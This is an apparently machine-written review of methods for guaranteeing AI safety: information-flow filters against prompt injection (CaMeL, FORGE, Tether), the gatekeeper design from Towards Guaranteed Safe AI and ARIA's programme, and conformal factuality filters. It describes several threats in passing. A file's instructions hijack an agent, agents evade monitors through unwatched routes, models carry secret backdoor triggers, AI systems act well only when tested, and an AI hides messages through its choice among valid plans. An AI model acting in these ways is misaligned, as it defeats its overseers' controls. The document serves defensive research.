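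A careless request can also defeat the separation between plan and data. *The LLMbda Calculus* (2026) reports tests of CaMeL with its policies switched off, in which the user asked the agent to read a file and follow the instructions in it precisely. The planning model wrote a loop that could carry out any instructions in the file, so an attacker who controlled the file could choose the agent's actions. With the policies on, CaMeL blocked every attack but completed far fewer tasks.

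### The cost in completed tasks

AgentDojo, a benchmark for prompt injection, has 97 ordinary tasks in banking, travel, messaging and office work, along with hundreds of attacks. *Open Challenges in Multi-Agent Security* (2025) reports that CaMeL stopped nearly all the attacks with comparable task performance. *SecureClaw* (2026), which presents a rival system, later tested an adapted version of CaMeL's code. None of 629 attacks succeeded, but CaMeL completed only 29 of the 97 tasks when there was no attack, while SecureClaw completed 59.

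Palumbo, Choudhary and colleagues (2026), in *Formal Policy Enforcement for Agentic Systems*, measured the cost of similar rules against an undefended agent. Their system, FORGE, records which messages and tool results may have influenced each action. It then applies rules such as "block an external email if untrusted text influenced it and it contains sensitive data". They tested two sets of rules on an agent that used the model GPT-4o:

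| Defence | Tasks completed | Successful attacks |
|---|---|---|
| None | 79.0% | 25.2% |
| Limited choice of tools | 72.4% | 4.2% |
| FORGE with information-flow rules | 32.2% | 1.5% |
| FORGE with rules for each action | 57.3% | 1.7% |

The information-flow rules, taken from an earlier system called FIDES, forbid any consequential action once the agent has read untrusted text. The other, more flexible rules check whether the user asked for the action and whether details such as the recipient came from an acceptable source. These checks recovered more than half of the lost tasks with almost no increase in successful attacks.

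The second row of the table shows a simpler defence, in which a language model reads the user's request and picks the tools the agent may use. It stopped most attacks with much smaller drawbacks. A developer who cares mainly about average results might reasonably prefer it. The argument for FORGE is that its rules also hold against attacks that no benchmark includes.

Enforcement can also help an agent complete tasks. In simulated airline customer service, FORGE raised the success rate from 74.7 to 81.5 percent. The airline's rules were part of the task, and when FORGE blocked an action, it returned the reason so the agent could correct its mistake.

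Some rules concern the order of events, as in the water tank. For example, a company might require approval before an agent disconnects a computer from its network. CaMeL checks each tool call separately, so Nikolaou and colleagues add a step that checks the whole plan against rules in temporal logic before any tool runs. If a plan breaks a rule, this step produces an example of the violation, which the planning model can use to repair the plan. *VIGIL* (2026) describes a system that enforces such rules while the agent is working.

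### Proofs about the rules themselves

Coding agents are harder to filter because one command can run a program that does almost anything. Tether, a system from Google DeepMind and other institutions (Sistla, Solko-Breslin and colleagues, 2026), runs each command in a disposable copy of the file system. It records which files the command reads and writes, and holds back its network requests. It makes the changes permanent only if the policy allows everything the command did.

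Tether also updates the labels on files. Suppose an agent uploads a harmless report, copies a confidential file over it, and then repeats the upload command. Tether allows the first upload and blocks the second, because the report now carries the confidential file's label.

The policy is written in Lean, and Sistla and colleagues proved seven properties of it. One is that data labelled secret never reaches the agent. The proofs cover every sequence of allowed actions, however long. They assume that Tether correctly identifies what each command did, so the trusted base includes the software that records commands as well as the operating system.

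In tests on two benchmarks, Tether blocked all 344 harmful runs and wrongly stopped 74 of 1,590 harmless ones (4.7 percent). Claude Code's Auto Mode, a monitor based on a language model, caught 91.6 percent of the harmful runs and stopped 9.7 percent of the harmless ones. With Tether's policy, Auto Mode stopped only 3.5 percent of the harmless runs, but it also caught fewer of the harmful ones, 89.2 percent.

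These results probably overstate how well Tether works, because the tests included only runs in which it could trace every action, and its designers had refined the policy using runs from the benchmarks. Even a low rate of false alarms could be a nuisance in practice. If one run in a thousand were malicious, a false alarm rate of 4.7 percent would mean about 47 false alarms for every real attack.

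### Wrong models and missing information

A shield's guarantee fails if its model of the surroundings is wrong. *Probabilistic Shielding for Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2025) proves that a shielded agent is safe, but assumes the probabilities relevant to safety are known. *Robust Shielding for Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2026) relaxes this assumption by learning the probabilities from data and adding margins for error. Its shield keeps the agent safe under every set of probabilities within the margins, so the guarantee holds in the real environment with a stated level of confidence. The margins do not help with a hazard that is missing from the model, such as a staircase left off a robot's map.

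A shield with a perfect model can still fail if the sensors are wrong. If the tank's gauge is stuck at 50 litres, the shield will let the agent open the valve even when the tank is nearly full. Researchers have built shields for agents with incomplete information about their surroundings, but these shields still need a correct description of how the sensors can fail.

Filters for language-model agents have the same weakness. Palumbo and colleagues state that FORGE's guarantee holds only if FORGE intercepts every relevant action and the facts it uses are accurate. An agent that opens a network connection by a route FORGE does not monitor can avoid the rules.

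Tether's designers handle missing information mainly by assuming the worst. If a program reads one file and then writes another, Tether treats data as having passed between them. This catches hidden transfers but causes false alarms. For example, an agent that searches a whole disk for a word will open secret files, and Tether then treats it as having read them. Sistla and colleagues also generated random chains of file operations with known effects and checked whether Tether tracked them correctly.

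### Bad rules and harmful actions that the rules permit

Like any specification, a filter's rules can contain mistakes, and good rules are hard to write. Sistla and colleagues say that practical policies for SELinux, a security system for the Linux operating system, took about five years to develop. Their own policy has 24 rules and many exceptions.

A language model can translate ordinary instructions into formal rules, but *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* (2026) points out that these translations usually have no guarantee of correctness. Palumbo and colleagues recommend checking that every instruction has a matching rule and that every rule has a basis in the instructions. Tether's proofs allow a stronger check, in which a person states a simple requirement, such as "secret data never leaves this computer", and uses Lean to confirm that the 24 rules together enforce it. Someone still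 has to think of the requirement and label the right files as secret.

The hardest problem is harm done through actions that the rules permit. A coding agent must be allowed to edit code, and it could use that permission to insert a security flaw. No label or file path distinguishes the flaw from a legitimate edit. Sistla and colleagues estimate that no formal monitor can judge 28 percent of the runs in one of their benchmarks and 22 percent in the other, because judging them requires understanding the content.

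They suggest adding a language model that classifies such actions, but then the guarantee holds only if the classifier is right. *What Can Be Enforced?* (2026) states a similar limit on its results, which certify only that an agent follows rules given fixed judgements about its actions, or that the average risk stays below a bound. Stricter permissions would help in some cases, but a coding agent has to be able to edit code. To block harmful edits while allowing good ones, a filter has to predict their consequences, either with a world model, as in the gatekeeper proposal, or with a learned estimate of harm.

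## The gatekeeper proposal: world model, specification and verifier

*Towards Guaranteed Safe AI*, by Dalrymple and colleagues, proposes a general design for filters that use a world model to predict what an action will do. A powerful AI proposes actions but never acts on the world directly, and a gatekeeper releases an action only if there is a guarantee that the risk is acceptable. The design also has a safety specification, which defines the acceptable outcomes and the acceptable level of risk. A verifier establishes that the action meets the specification according to the world model, for example by checking a proof.

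The water tank's shield had small versions of the same three parts. Dalrymple and colleagues want to extend the method to AI systems that diagnose diseases, drive cars or plan ways to stabilise the climate.

### One decision on an electricity grid

Nora Ammann directs Safeguarded AI, an ARIA programme that originally set out to build such gatekeepers. Its current plan, Ammann's *Safeguarded AI* (2026), lists energy dispatch (choosing which power stations run) as a possible application. The following example uses invented numbers.

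An AI proposes switching off a 300-megawatt gas plant for the next hour to save fuel. The harm to avoid is a blackout. The grid has 800 megawatts of spare capacity with the plant running and 500 without it. The world model contains two facts about the coming hour:

- A generator that supplies 400 megawatts has a 1 in 1,000 chance of failing, according to years of records.
- Electric cars will draw up to 300 megawatts more than usual, because a new tariff starts tonight. Nobody has records of how drivers respond, so the model gives a range and no probabilities.

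Ammann suggests a specification that sets an upper bound on the probability of harm relative to doing nothing. One way to write this is:

P(harm if the action is taken) − P(harm if nothing is done) ≤ ε

Suppose ε is 1 in 100,000, and doing nothing means leaving the plant on. With the plant on, the grid has 500 megawatts to spare even if the cars draw the full 300. That covers the loss of the generator, so the model predicts no blackout. With the plant off, the cars could reduce the spare capacity to 200 megawatts, and the loss of the generator would then cause a blackout. The action could therefore add a risk of 1 in 1,000, which is a hundred times the limit, so the gatekeeper refuses it and the plant stays on.

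The AI then proposes switching off the plant but keeping a 250-megawatt battery ready. Now a blackout requires both the generator to fail and the battery not to start. The battery fails to start once in 200 attempts. If the two failures are independent, the added risk is at most 1/1,000 × 1/200, or 1 in 200,000. This is within the limit, so the gatekeeper releases the action.

The AI has to support its proposal with a certificate. Here the certificate could be a short list of the possible failures and the worst demand in each case. A real grid has far too many states to list, but the AI can instead supply a function that gives every state a risk score. The verifier checks three conditions:

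- The score is never negative.
- The score is at least 1 in every blackout state.
- The expected score never rises from one step to the next, whatever happens within the model's ranges.

If all three conditions hold, the probability of ever reaching a blackout is at most the starting score. The same mathematics applies to a gambler who starts with £1, plays only fair games and cannot borrow. The gambler's expected wealth never rises, so the chance of ever reaching £100 is at most 1 percent. Ammann's plan includes training neural networks to find such scoring functions.

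Comparing the action with doing nothing matters most when the grid is already in trouble. If a storm created a 2 percent risk of a blackout, a fixed limit of 1 in 100,000 would block every action, including one that cut the risk to 1 percent. A limit relative to doing nothing would allow the action that cut the risk. However, an extra risk of 1 in 100,000 every hour could add up to almost 9 percent over a year.

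### Uncertainty without a single probability

Engineers can estimate the generator's probability of failure from records, but they have no basis for assigning a probability to how drivers will respond to the tariff. Economists call this second kind of uncertainty Knightian. An engineer could guess that the cars are equally likely to draw an extra 300 megawatts or nothing extra. That would halve the calculated risk of the first plan, to 1 in 2,000, but the figure would be only as reliable as the guess.

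Dalrymple and colleagues avoid the guess in their formal definition by letting a world model return a set of probability distributions for each state and action. The verifier can then require the specification to hold for every distribution in the set. In the grid example, each distribution gives the generator the same chance of failure but is based on a different assumption about the cars.

The same method can represent people. Dalrymple and colleagues doubt that anyone could write a model of human behaviour that is both accurate and understandable. A world model can instead list the things a person might do, without assigning them probabilities, and the verifier checks that the system is safe whichever of them the person does.

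Ammann's *In response to critiques of Guaranteed Safe AI* calls a model of this type a sound overapproximation. It is sound because the truth lies somewhere within its ranges. For example, a model that predicts a temperature below 50 degrees can be right without predicting the exact temperature.

A wide range makes the model more likely to be right but the gatekeeper less useful. If the cars might draw 800 megawatts, the plan with the battery could leave the grid 50 megawatts short even if nothing failed. The gatekeeper would reject that plan, and the gas plant would run every night until someone learned more about the drivers.

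### Levels of rigour

Dalrymple and colleagues grade the possible versions of each component by how much safety each version would provide if it worked. The grades do not measure how easy a version is to build.

| Level | World model | Specification | Verifier |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | None | None | No quantitative guarantee |
| 1 | Trained black-box simulator | Human judges | Ad hoc tests |
| 2 | Machine-learned causal models, tested against human-made ones | Ordinary language, interpreted by a black-box AI | Standardised tests |
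| 3 | Causal models that experts have fully audited | Handwritten rules for limited properties | Randomised tests built from templates |
| 4 | Models proved to be sound abstractions of physical laws | Logic that uses learned concepts | Automated search for failures |
| 5 | None needed, because the specification covers all possible worlds | AI-written parts, all audited by people | Search that also uses the AI's internal states |
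| 6 | | Handwritten rules for comprehensive safety | Search that would cover every input if it ran forever |
| 7 | | Everything people might want, in every context | The same, starting where failures are likeliest |
| 8 | | | Search with a known limit on what remains unchecked |
| 9 | | | Proved upper bound on the probability of failure |
| 10 | | | The same, with a proof short enough for people to check |

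"Towards Guaranteed Safe AI" says that strong guarantees need a verifier at level 8 or above. But a high level in one component cannot make up for a low level in another. For example, a level 9 verifier with a level 1 world model would prove an exact statement about a simulator that nobody understands.

Within a single system, an engineer might model a sensor very rigorously and the people around it only loosely. For complicated systems such as economies, Dalrymple and colleagues expect that AI will have to write much of the world model. They want it written as a program that experts can read and check for mistakes.

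### Why not rely on other methods?

Dalrymple and colleagues argue that tests alone cannot justify releasing very capable AI. ChatGPT went through months of evaluation before its release, and users found ways around its safeguards within a day. Someone could also train a model to misbehave in response to a secret trigger that testers have almost no chance of finding. A deceptive AI might recognise a test and behave well only during it. The use of powerful AI will also create situations that no test included.

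Another approach is to understand the AI's own neural network well enough to prove that it is safe. Dalrymple and colleagues think this may be harder than modelling the world. The rules of chess, for example, are much simpler than a program that plays chess well.

These arguments give good reasons to want more than tests, but they do not show that anyone can build an adequate world model. Dalrymple and colleagues argue separately that a dangerous AI would have to carry out complicated plans reliably, so if such an AI is possible, sufficiently accurate world models should be too. But a gatekeeper has to judge every plan it receives, whereas an attacker needs only one that works. The gatekeeper can refuse plans its model does not cover, but limiting the AI to familiar situations makes it less useful.

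They also point out that every safety method depends on assumptions about the world, and a world model at least makes them explicit. Regulators and the public could examine a written model and specification and argue about how much risk to accept, which they could not do with assumptions hidden in an AI's training data.

### Is provable safety the only path?

In *Provably safe systems*, Tegmark and Omohundro (2023) make the stronger claim that mathematical proof is the only way to guarantee control of artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that matches people at most intellectual work.

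Their plan extends proofs to hardware. Computer chips would run only programs that came with a proof of safety, and DNA synthesis machines and drones would have similar controls. A terrorist who used AI to design and release a virus would then face a separate barrier at each stage.

They expect the AI systems that people deploy to be ordinary code that a computer can verify, rather than neural networks. Neural networks would discover useful methods, and other tools would convert these into code. In his talk *Provably Safe AI*, Tegmark describes a toy example in which a network learned to add numbers, an automated tool translated what it had learned into Python, and a proof in Dafny showed that the program was correct for all numbers. He also proposes making AGI illegal unless it has quantitative safety bounds, as the law already requires for medicines.

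Tegmark and Omohundro base their main argument on Gödel's completeness theorem, by which any statement that is true in every structure satisfying a set of axioms can be proved from those axioms. They argue that because computers have a finite number of states, if a computer's safety property has no proof, there must be some way to violate it. A sufficiently powerful AI might find that way, and a malicious one would use it. They conclude that people need technology for which a safety proof exists.

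If a finite computer is completely described and no proof of its safety exists, then some violation must be possible. This inference does not need Gödel's theorem, because if no violation were possible, checking every state would prove it. But a device with 1,000 bits of memory has about 10³⁰¹ possible states, so the shortest proof might be too long for anyone to find or store. A system can therefore be safe even though nobody will ever have a proof of it. If a flaw exists, it may also be too hard for any attacker to find.

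The theorem also applies only to the description. If the axioms describe a chip's circuits but leave out the effects of heat, a proof cannot rule out an attack that heats the chip until it makes errors. *Provably safe systems* therefore gives a strong reason to obtain proofs where possible, but does not show that other methods must fail. Tegmark and Omohundro acknowledge that some components of their plan do not exist yet.

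Even a proof that starts from the laws of physics has assumptions. *On Controllability of AI* (2020) quotes the AI researcher Ben Goertzel, who warns that such a proof might become irrelevant when physicists next revise those laws. Dalrymple and colleagues reply that current theories are extremely reliable in many familiar conditions, and that a specification can require a system to stay within those conditions.

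### Can anyone model the world well enough?

Dickson (2024), in *Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety*, argues that nobody can model the physical world well enough to give strong guarantees against the most serious AI threats in the near term. One of his examples is the Perseverance rover, which landed on Mars in 2021. Engineers had used formal verification to rule out certain failures in its software, but they had no proof that it would land safely or that its computer would not short-circuit.

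About half of all Mars missions have failed, and one analysis attributes about 20 percent of the risk to software. By those figures, perfect software would lower the failure rate only from 50 to about 40 percent. Dickson adds that self-driving cars come with no guarantee against crashing, despite heavy investment and some use of formal verification.

Ammann agrees that the guarantees apply to a model, but replies that the model only has to be sound and that a monitor can compare its predictions with what happens. If the cars on the grid drew 350 megawatts, the monitor would detect that the model was wrong, and a backup controller could restart the gas plant. This helps only if the plant can restart before the generator fails.

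Biology is a harder test. Dalrymple and colleagues propose an AI that checks whether a DNA sequence's risk of harmful use is below a set limit. Dickson argues that predicting precisely how a new virus would affect people would require simulating a whole human body, with its 36 trillion cells, over several years. In 2022, one of the most advanced simulations covered 20 minutes in the life of a single very simple cell.

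Ammann replies that a gatekeeper needs a much less detailed prediction. To guarantee that a virus cannot infect people, the gatekeeper could check whether any of the virus's proteins can help it enter a human cell. This test would also block some useful gene therapies, but it would not require a simulation of the body. It would still be very difficult. In his talk *Formal Verification is Overrated*, Hatfield-Dodds says that proposals of this kind would need something like a thousand years of progress in microbiology. The test would also miss some dangers, such as a harmful gene that someone inserts into human cells with the gene-editing tool CRISPR.

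Omohundro gives a simpler answer in a comment on Ammann's reply. A biosafety board would list safe sequences, and the synthesis machine would make only those. This is much more practical because the machine needs no model of biology. However, as with the bank's list of permitted accounts, the guarantee would be only that the machine follows the list. The board would still have to decide which sequences are safe, and researchers would need its approval to make new ones.

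Dickson also objects that even a perfect model needs accurate data about the starting conditions. Scientists who mapped about a millionth of a human brain produced 1.4 petabytes of data, and the map still needed manual correction. Ammann replies that a model that uses ranges does not need complete data. The grid's operator, for example, needs an upper limit on the cars' demand but does not need to know where each driver is. This is a good answer for a grid, where physical limits and past records can keep the ranges narrow, but it is less convincing for a conversation that might persuade someone to do almost anything.

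### Will AI help in time, and will the proofs stay true?

Some advocates hope that AI will do most of the modelling. Dickson accepts that AI can help with proofs but expects it to help much less with models and specifications. Experts have spent millions of hours on those problems, so he doubts that AI of human ability would solve them soon. If the problems require superintelligence, he argues, the help will come too late. Ammann expects narrower AI assistants to suggest parts of a model and find counterexamples while people check the results.

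Progress since then supports parts of both views. AI systems can now write very large machine-checked proofs, which makes the verifier much easier to build. But they still make serious mistakes when describing existing software, and software is easier to describe than a power station or a human body.

Dickson's final objection is that a proof about a physical device may not describe the device in front of its user. The factory may have made a mistake, or someone may have altered the device later. Continued confidence would require repeated inspections, and AI companies might refuse them. The problem is worse for a chatbot, because a user on the internet cannot see which system is answering.

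Ammann suggests cryptographic methods that link a certificate to a particular system, and tamper-resistant hardware. These would make it much harder to swap one device for another, but they do not show that a sensor is still accurate after ten years of wear, so the guarantee still depends on maintenance. Tegmark and Omohundro themselves list reliable sensors and tamper detection among the problems researchers need to solve.

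### Short guarantees and hidden messages

Dickson expects that any guarantees about the physical world will last only a short time. Ammann replies that short guarantees can be enough if a simpler backup controller can always take over. Before each step, the gatekeeper checks that the backup could still return the system to safety afterwards, so it does not have to predict the AI's actions for the next year. But someone has to prove that the backup works, and it could not undo some actions, such as releasing a virus.

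A gatekeeper's design also has to account for what an AI could communicate through its choices. If 1,024 different schedules for a grid all meet the specification, the AI can send a hidden 10-bit message by choosing among them. Ammann suggests requiring a proof that the proposed solution is the only acceptable one. The AI could then only give that solution or decline to answer, which conveys at most one bit. Where many solutions are acceptable, the gatekeeper could instead limit how much information the choice can carry.

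Ammann considers gatekeepers suitable for well-understood systems such as electricity grids and supply chains, but not for chatbots, because language is too open-ended. In a comment on her reply, Hatfield-Dodds complains that advocates talk about closed, well-understood settings when discussing whether the method is feasible, but about the dangers of advanced AI when explaining why it matters. He calls the proposal "vaporware" and asks for a demonstration.

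He also argues that a monitor would be pointless if the guarantee were real. That objection is weaker, because the guarantee depends on the world model and the monitor can reveal that the model is wrong. His complaint about scope is harder to answer, since most people use AI through language. Ammann's best response is that protecting power grids, water supplies and other infrastructure would limit the damage a hostile AI could do, even if that AI had no gatekeeper.

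### What happened to ARIA's programme

ARIA's £59 million Safeguarded AI programme aimed to provide the missing demonstration. David Dalrymple, a lead author of *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI*, was its first director. The original plan, published in early 2024, had three parts. Researchers would develop languages and software for world models, specifications and proofs. A non-profit would receive £18 million to develop AI that could use these tools. Other teams would apply the resulting gatekeeper to real problems, such as running energy networks and clinical trials.

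ARIA's *Safeguarded AI* project list names 22 mathematical theory projects, which were to produce a single, dissertation-length definition of the new languages. In April 2025, the University of Oxford's *Oxford researchers awarded ARIA funding to develop safety-first AI* reported that nine teams would work on applications.

In November 2025 ARIA cancelled the £18 million part, shortly before applications for its main phase closed. In ARIA's interview *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot* (2025), Dalrymple said that each new frontier model over the previous year had been more capable than he expected. He now thought AI companies would soon develop many of the necessary skills anyway, so a separate team would add much less. He had also thought the selection would probably end without a winner. ARIA moved the money to the mathematical tools.

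ARIA later dropped the planned second phase of applications to physical systems but allowed existing projects to finish. According to ARIA's *Safeguarded AI* programme page, the original plan assumed that companies might not make high-risk AI openly available, in which case a gatekeeper could offer a safer way to use it. Rapid progress proved that assumption wrong.

Ammann replaced Dalrymple as director, and Dalrymple became an adviser. Her May 2026 plan gives another reason for the change: countries had become less likely to agree in time to put powerful AI behind gatekeepers. The programme, which is due to end in late 2027, now aims to help large numbers of AI agents produce verified software, hardware designs and models. Its first priority is cybersecurity. Energy grids and other physical systems remain possible applications.

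One application team, led by the company HASH, studied the supply of medicines. According to ARIA, it interviewed more than 80 people in the industry, built mathematical models of supply chains and identified promising uses for AI. The team is now working with companies to build and test products. These results show that people in the industry can help build such models, but not that a gatekeeper can keep a real supply chain safe.

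By late 2026 ARIA was funding eight cybersecurity projects with £22 million, on subjects ranging from containing AI agents to protecting code on millions of Android devices. ARIA had also invited more proposals, offering £2.5 million to £3.5 million per team, according to Innovate UK Business Connect's *ARIA* funding notice.

Dalrymple's leading idea for a demonstration in 2025 was a verified firewall to protect the internet connections of power grids, water systems and air traffic control. A firewall has a better chance of early success than a gatekeeper for the grid itself because it handles digital messages that engineers can describe exactly. Ammann cites a precedent from an American military research programme, in which verified software, including seL4, withstood sustained attacks by testers on real systems, one of them a helicopter with people on board.

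The new projects are closer to the machine-checked software described earlier than to the original gatekeeper, because they need no model of electricity demand or human biology. They still need a model of what an attacker can do, called a threat model, and it can also be incomplete. ARIA's *Safeguarded AI* funding page therefore calls for a separate team of testers to attack each verified system. If they break in without violating a proved property, they will have found something the specification or the threat model left out.

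## Statistical limits on false claims in an answer

Conformal prediction offers a weaker guarantee than a gatekeeper, but it works for ordinary language and doesn't need a world model or a formal specification. People label a sample of an AI's past answers as right or wrong, and a program uses the labels to decide how much of each new answer to release. The mathematician Vladimir Vovk and his collaborators developed the theory over several decades, according to *A Gentle Introduction to Conformal Prediction and Distribution-Free Uncertainty Quantification* (2021).

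### How 99 examples support a 90 percent guarantee

Suppose a hospital's AI answers multiple-choice questions about drug doses by giving each option a probability. For each question, the hospital wants a set of options that contains the right one at least 90 percent of the time. It collects 99 questions with known answers, called the calibration set, and scores each one, with higher scores where the AI did worse. A simple score is one minus the probability the AI assigned to the right answer, so a probability of 0.7 gives a score of 0.3.

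The hospital sorts the 99 scores and takes the 90th smallest as its threshold. Suppose this is 0.8. For each new question, the system returns every option that scores 0.8 or less, which means every option with a probability of at least 0.2.

The proof assumes that the 99 old questions and the new one are exchangeable, meaning that they were equally likely to arrive in any order. Independent random draws from the same source satisfy this. The score of the right answer to the new question is then equally likely to have any rank among the 100 scores. It falls within the threshold exactly when it is among the 90 smallest, which has a probability of 90/100.

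In general, with n calibration examples and an error limit of α, the threshold is the kth smallest score, where k is (n + 1)(1 − α) rounded up. If no two scores are equal,

1 − α ≤ P(the set contains the right answer) ≤ 1 − α + 1/(n + 1)

For 99 examples and a 10 percent limit, the bounds are 90 and 91 percent. Ties can push the probability above the upper bound but not below the lower one.

*Theoretical Foundations of Conformal Prediction* emphasises that the guarantee holds however poor the model is. A poor model gives right answers high scores, which raises the threshold and makes the sets larger.

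The number of labelled examples limits how strict the guarantee can be. With n examples, the smallest useful error limit α is 1/(n + 1), so a limit of one in a million requires at least 999,999 examples. The method is therefore much better suited to limiting common mistakes than rare disasters.

### Removing doubtful claims

A set of candidate answers is little help to someone who wants a biography or an explanation of a drug. The method in *Language Models with Conformal Factuality Guarantees* (Mohri and Hashimoto, 2024) returns a single answer with the doubtful claims removed. GPT-4 writes an answer, splits it into claims and scores each one. For the most successful score, which measures consistency, GPT-4 answers the same question five more times, and the system counts how many of those answers support each claim.

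Suppose an answer about a drug makes four claims, with scores of 5, 4, 2 and 1, and only the claim that scores 2 is false. To remove it, a filter must remove every claim scoring 2 or less, including the true claim that scores 1, so the cutoff for this answer is 2. The hospital finds the cutoff for each of 99 labelled answers and takes the 90th smallest, which might be 3. The filter then removes every claim scoring 3 or less from new answers. By the same argument, a new answer's cutoff is at most 3 with probability at least 90 percent, and in that case every remaining claim is true.

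GPT-4 then joins the remaining claims into readable prose. The guarantee assumes that this step adds no claims, so the step is part of the trusted base.

Mohri and Hashimoto tested the method on 50 questions from each of three datasets and labelled the claims themselves:

| Dataset | Answers wholly correct before | After | Claims removed |
|---|---|---|---|
| FActScore (biographies) | About 25% | About 80% | About half |
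| Natural Questions (Google searches) | About 78% | About 93% | About a quarter |
| MATH (competition problems) | About 75% | About 90% | About a tenth |

In one problem, GPT-4 had to add three powers of the imaginary number i and got the second one wrong. The filter deleted that step and returned the other two, leaving the user to work out the missing term. For a biography of a Colombian high jumper, the filter deleted everything, and the user received only a suggestion to try a search engine.

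### Keeping more of each answer

A filter can meet any target by deleting every claim, so its usefulness depends on how many claims it keeps, and that depends on the scores. If every false claim scored lower than every true one, a filter could remove only the false ones, but real scores are much less accurate.

In *Large language model validity via enhanced conformal prediction methods*, Cherian, Gibbs and Candès (2024) trained a program to combine four of the scores so as to keep as many claims as possible. On medical questions with a 90 percent target, this raised the share of claims kept from 24 to 39 percent.

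They also let the target vary. When GPT-3.5 answered a question about how often people need a shingles vaccine, a 90 percent target removed almost the whole answer, while a 63 percent target kept nearly all of it. The system reports the lower figure to the user. These figures are reliable on average, so among similar questions, answers labelled 70 to 80 percent are wholly correct 70 to 80 percent of the time. But a 63 percent target still leaves a 37 percent chance of at least one false claim, which is high for medical advice.

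*Multi-LLM Adaptive Conformal Inference for Reliable LLM Responses* (Noh, Lee and colleagues, 2026) keeps the same target but changes how the filter uses the scores. In the original method, an answer's cutoff depends entirely on its highest-scoring false claim, so one badly scored claim can make the filter much stricter. The new system combines the judgements of three language models to estimate the probability that each claim is true. It adds claims in order, starting with the most likely, and multiplies their probabilities, stopping before the product falls below a calibrated threshold. If four claims have probabilities of 0.99, 0.98, 0.95 and 0.7, the running products are about 0.99, 0.97, 0.92 and 0.65, so a threshold of 0.9 would keep the first three.

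They compared the share of claims each method kept on a set of medical questions:

| Target for wholly correct answers | Original method | Cherian, Gibbs and Candès, fixed target | Product of probabilities |
|---|---|---|---|
| 80% | 6% | 56% | 71% |
| 90% | 2% | 31% | 50% |
| 95% | 1% | 18% | 30% |

All three methods met their targets on average. The improvement is large, but the best method still discarded 70 percent of the claims at the strictest target. On biographies, it kept 25 percent of the claims at the 90 percent target. The answers came mainly from GPT-4 and GPT-3.5, and a current model that makes fewer false claims would probably have a smaller share of its claims discarded.

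Deletion also works badly when claims depend on one another, as they do in a mathematical proof. *Conformal Language Modeling via Posterior Sampling* (Emmenegger, Olausson and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that chooses among complete answers instead. It generates 20 answers, discards those whose combined score is too low, and picks at random from the rest, with abstention as an extra option. At strict targets on the MATH benchmark, this produced complete solutions more often than deletion did.

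The drawbacks are the computation needed to generate 20 answers and more frequent abstention. On biographies, an AI judge that counted abstentions as answers preferred the heavily edited versions. The choice between the methods therefore depends on whether a partial answer is useful.

### Withholding whole answers

A filter for false claims would let through accurate instructions for making a poison. Conformal risk control extends the method to other kinds of error, including toxic language. The developer defines a loss between 0 and 1 for each output and chooses the most permissive threshold that satisfies

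(total loss on the calibration set + 1) / (n + 1) ≤ α

The expected loss on a new question is then at most α, if a stricter threshold never increases the loss. Suppose the loss is 1 when the system releases a wrong answer and 0 otherwise. With 99 examples and an α of 10 percent, the threshold may let through at most nine wrong answers, because (9 + 1)/100 is 10 percent.

Chen and Li (2026), in *Decoupling Solving from Abstention*, used this rule to decide when a small model should submit its answer to a problem. They first trained the model to solve as many problems as it could, then calibrated a threshold for abstaining. Their score measures how low a probability the model assigned to the least likely tenth of the words and symbols in its answer. It needs only one answer per problem, so calibration adds almost no computation to running the model.

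On Omni-MATH, a set of hard mathematics problems, the limit on wrong submissions was 6.5 percent of all problems. With the tighter of two caps on output length, wrong submissions fell from 30.3 to 5.8 percent, and correct submissions fell from about 29 to 17 percent. The guarantee held, but the system answered only about 22 percent of the problems, and roughly a quarter of those answers were wrong. A user who saw only the submitted answers would have found the model quite unreliable. Results were much better on programming problems. With the looser cap, wrong submissions fell from 11.8 to 4.8 percent, and 91.9 percent of the submitted programs were correct.

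A developer can instead limit the error rate among the answers that users receive. Kotte (2026), in *When Can Conformal Risk Control Certify LLM Outputs?*, calculates how much abstention this requires. Suppose a model gets 24 of 100 questions wrong and the limit is 10 percent. Even a perfect score, which withheld only wrong answers, would have to withhold x of them, where

(24 − x) / (100 − x) = 0.10

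This gives x ≈ 15.6. In general, a model with an error rate of μ must abstain at least (μ − α)/(1 − α) of the time. Kotte's models got about 80 percent of one set of factual questions wrong, so they had to abstain at least 78 percent of the time on that set.

Real scores are imperfect, so the actual rate is higher than the minimum. Kotte tested 716 combinations of model, dataset, score and error limit, and the best of three statistical methods could certify only 80 at strict limits. Only a more accurate model, not better statistics, can lower the minimum.

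### An average over questions

The 90 percent figure is an average over possible calibration sets as well as over questions. An unlucky sample of 99 questions can produce a threshold that is too loose, which the hospital will then use every day. If the questions are independent, the true coverage typically differs from 90 percent by about 3 percentage points. Mohri and Hashimoto calibrated on only 25 questions at a time and found a standard deviation of about 9 points, though some of that came from testing on only 25 questions. A larger calibration set reduces this variation.

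The original method's reliability varies between kinds of question. When Noh and colleagues aimed for 80 percent of answers to medical questions to be wholly correct, the method achieved 84 percent in the group with the lowest risk of false claims but only 73 percent in the group with the highest. Cherian and colleagues found that it was also less reliable for biographies of people whose Wikipedia pages had few readers.

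The usual remedy is to calibrate each group separately. Noh and colleagues did this and reached 80 percent in the high-risk group. Cherian and colleagues fit a threshold that depends on features of the question, which allows groups to overlap. *Conditional Factuality Controlled LLMs with Generalization Certificates via Conformal Sampling* (2026) reports that this kind of threshold also made results more reliable within groups.

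Both remedies need more labelled data. *Adaptive Conformal Prediction for Improving Factuality of Generations by Large Language Models* (2026) describes an experiment that used 300 answers in each of eight categories, such as films and landmarks. Someone also has to choose the groups in advance. If the hospital calibrates separately for each ward but the AI is unreliable about one particular drug, there is still no separate guarantee for patients who take that drug.

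### When the questions or the model change

The hospital's guarantee also depends on future questions being like past ones. Kotte tested what happens when they differ by calibrating the threshold on one dataset and using it on another. In 16 such transfers, where the model's error rate on the new data was above the limit, the system exceeded the limit 14 times.

A change in the model can have the same effect. Chen, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Is Conformal Factuality for RAG-based LLMs Robust?*, calibrated a filter on claims written by GPT-4 and used it on answers from a smaller model. Correctness fell below the target, most clearly on mathematics. *Auditing Conformal Prediction for Language Models Under Inference-Time Model Shift* (2026) found that storing a model's parameters less precisely, or changing how randomly it picks words, could invalidate a threshold even when the kind of question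 stayed the same. A developer who changes either setting therefore needs to calibrate again.

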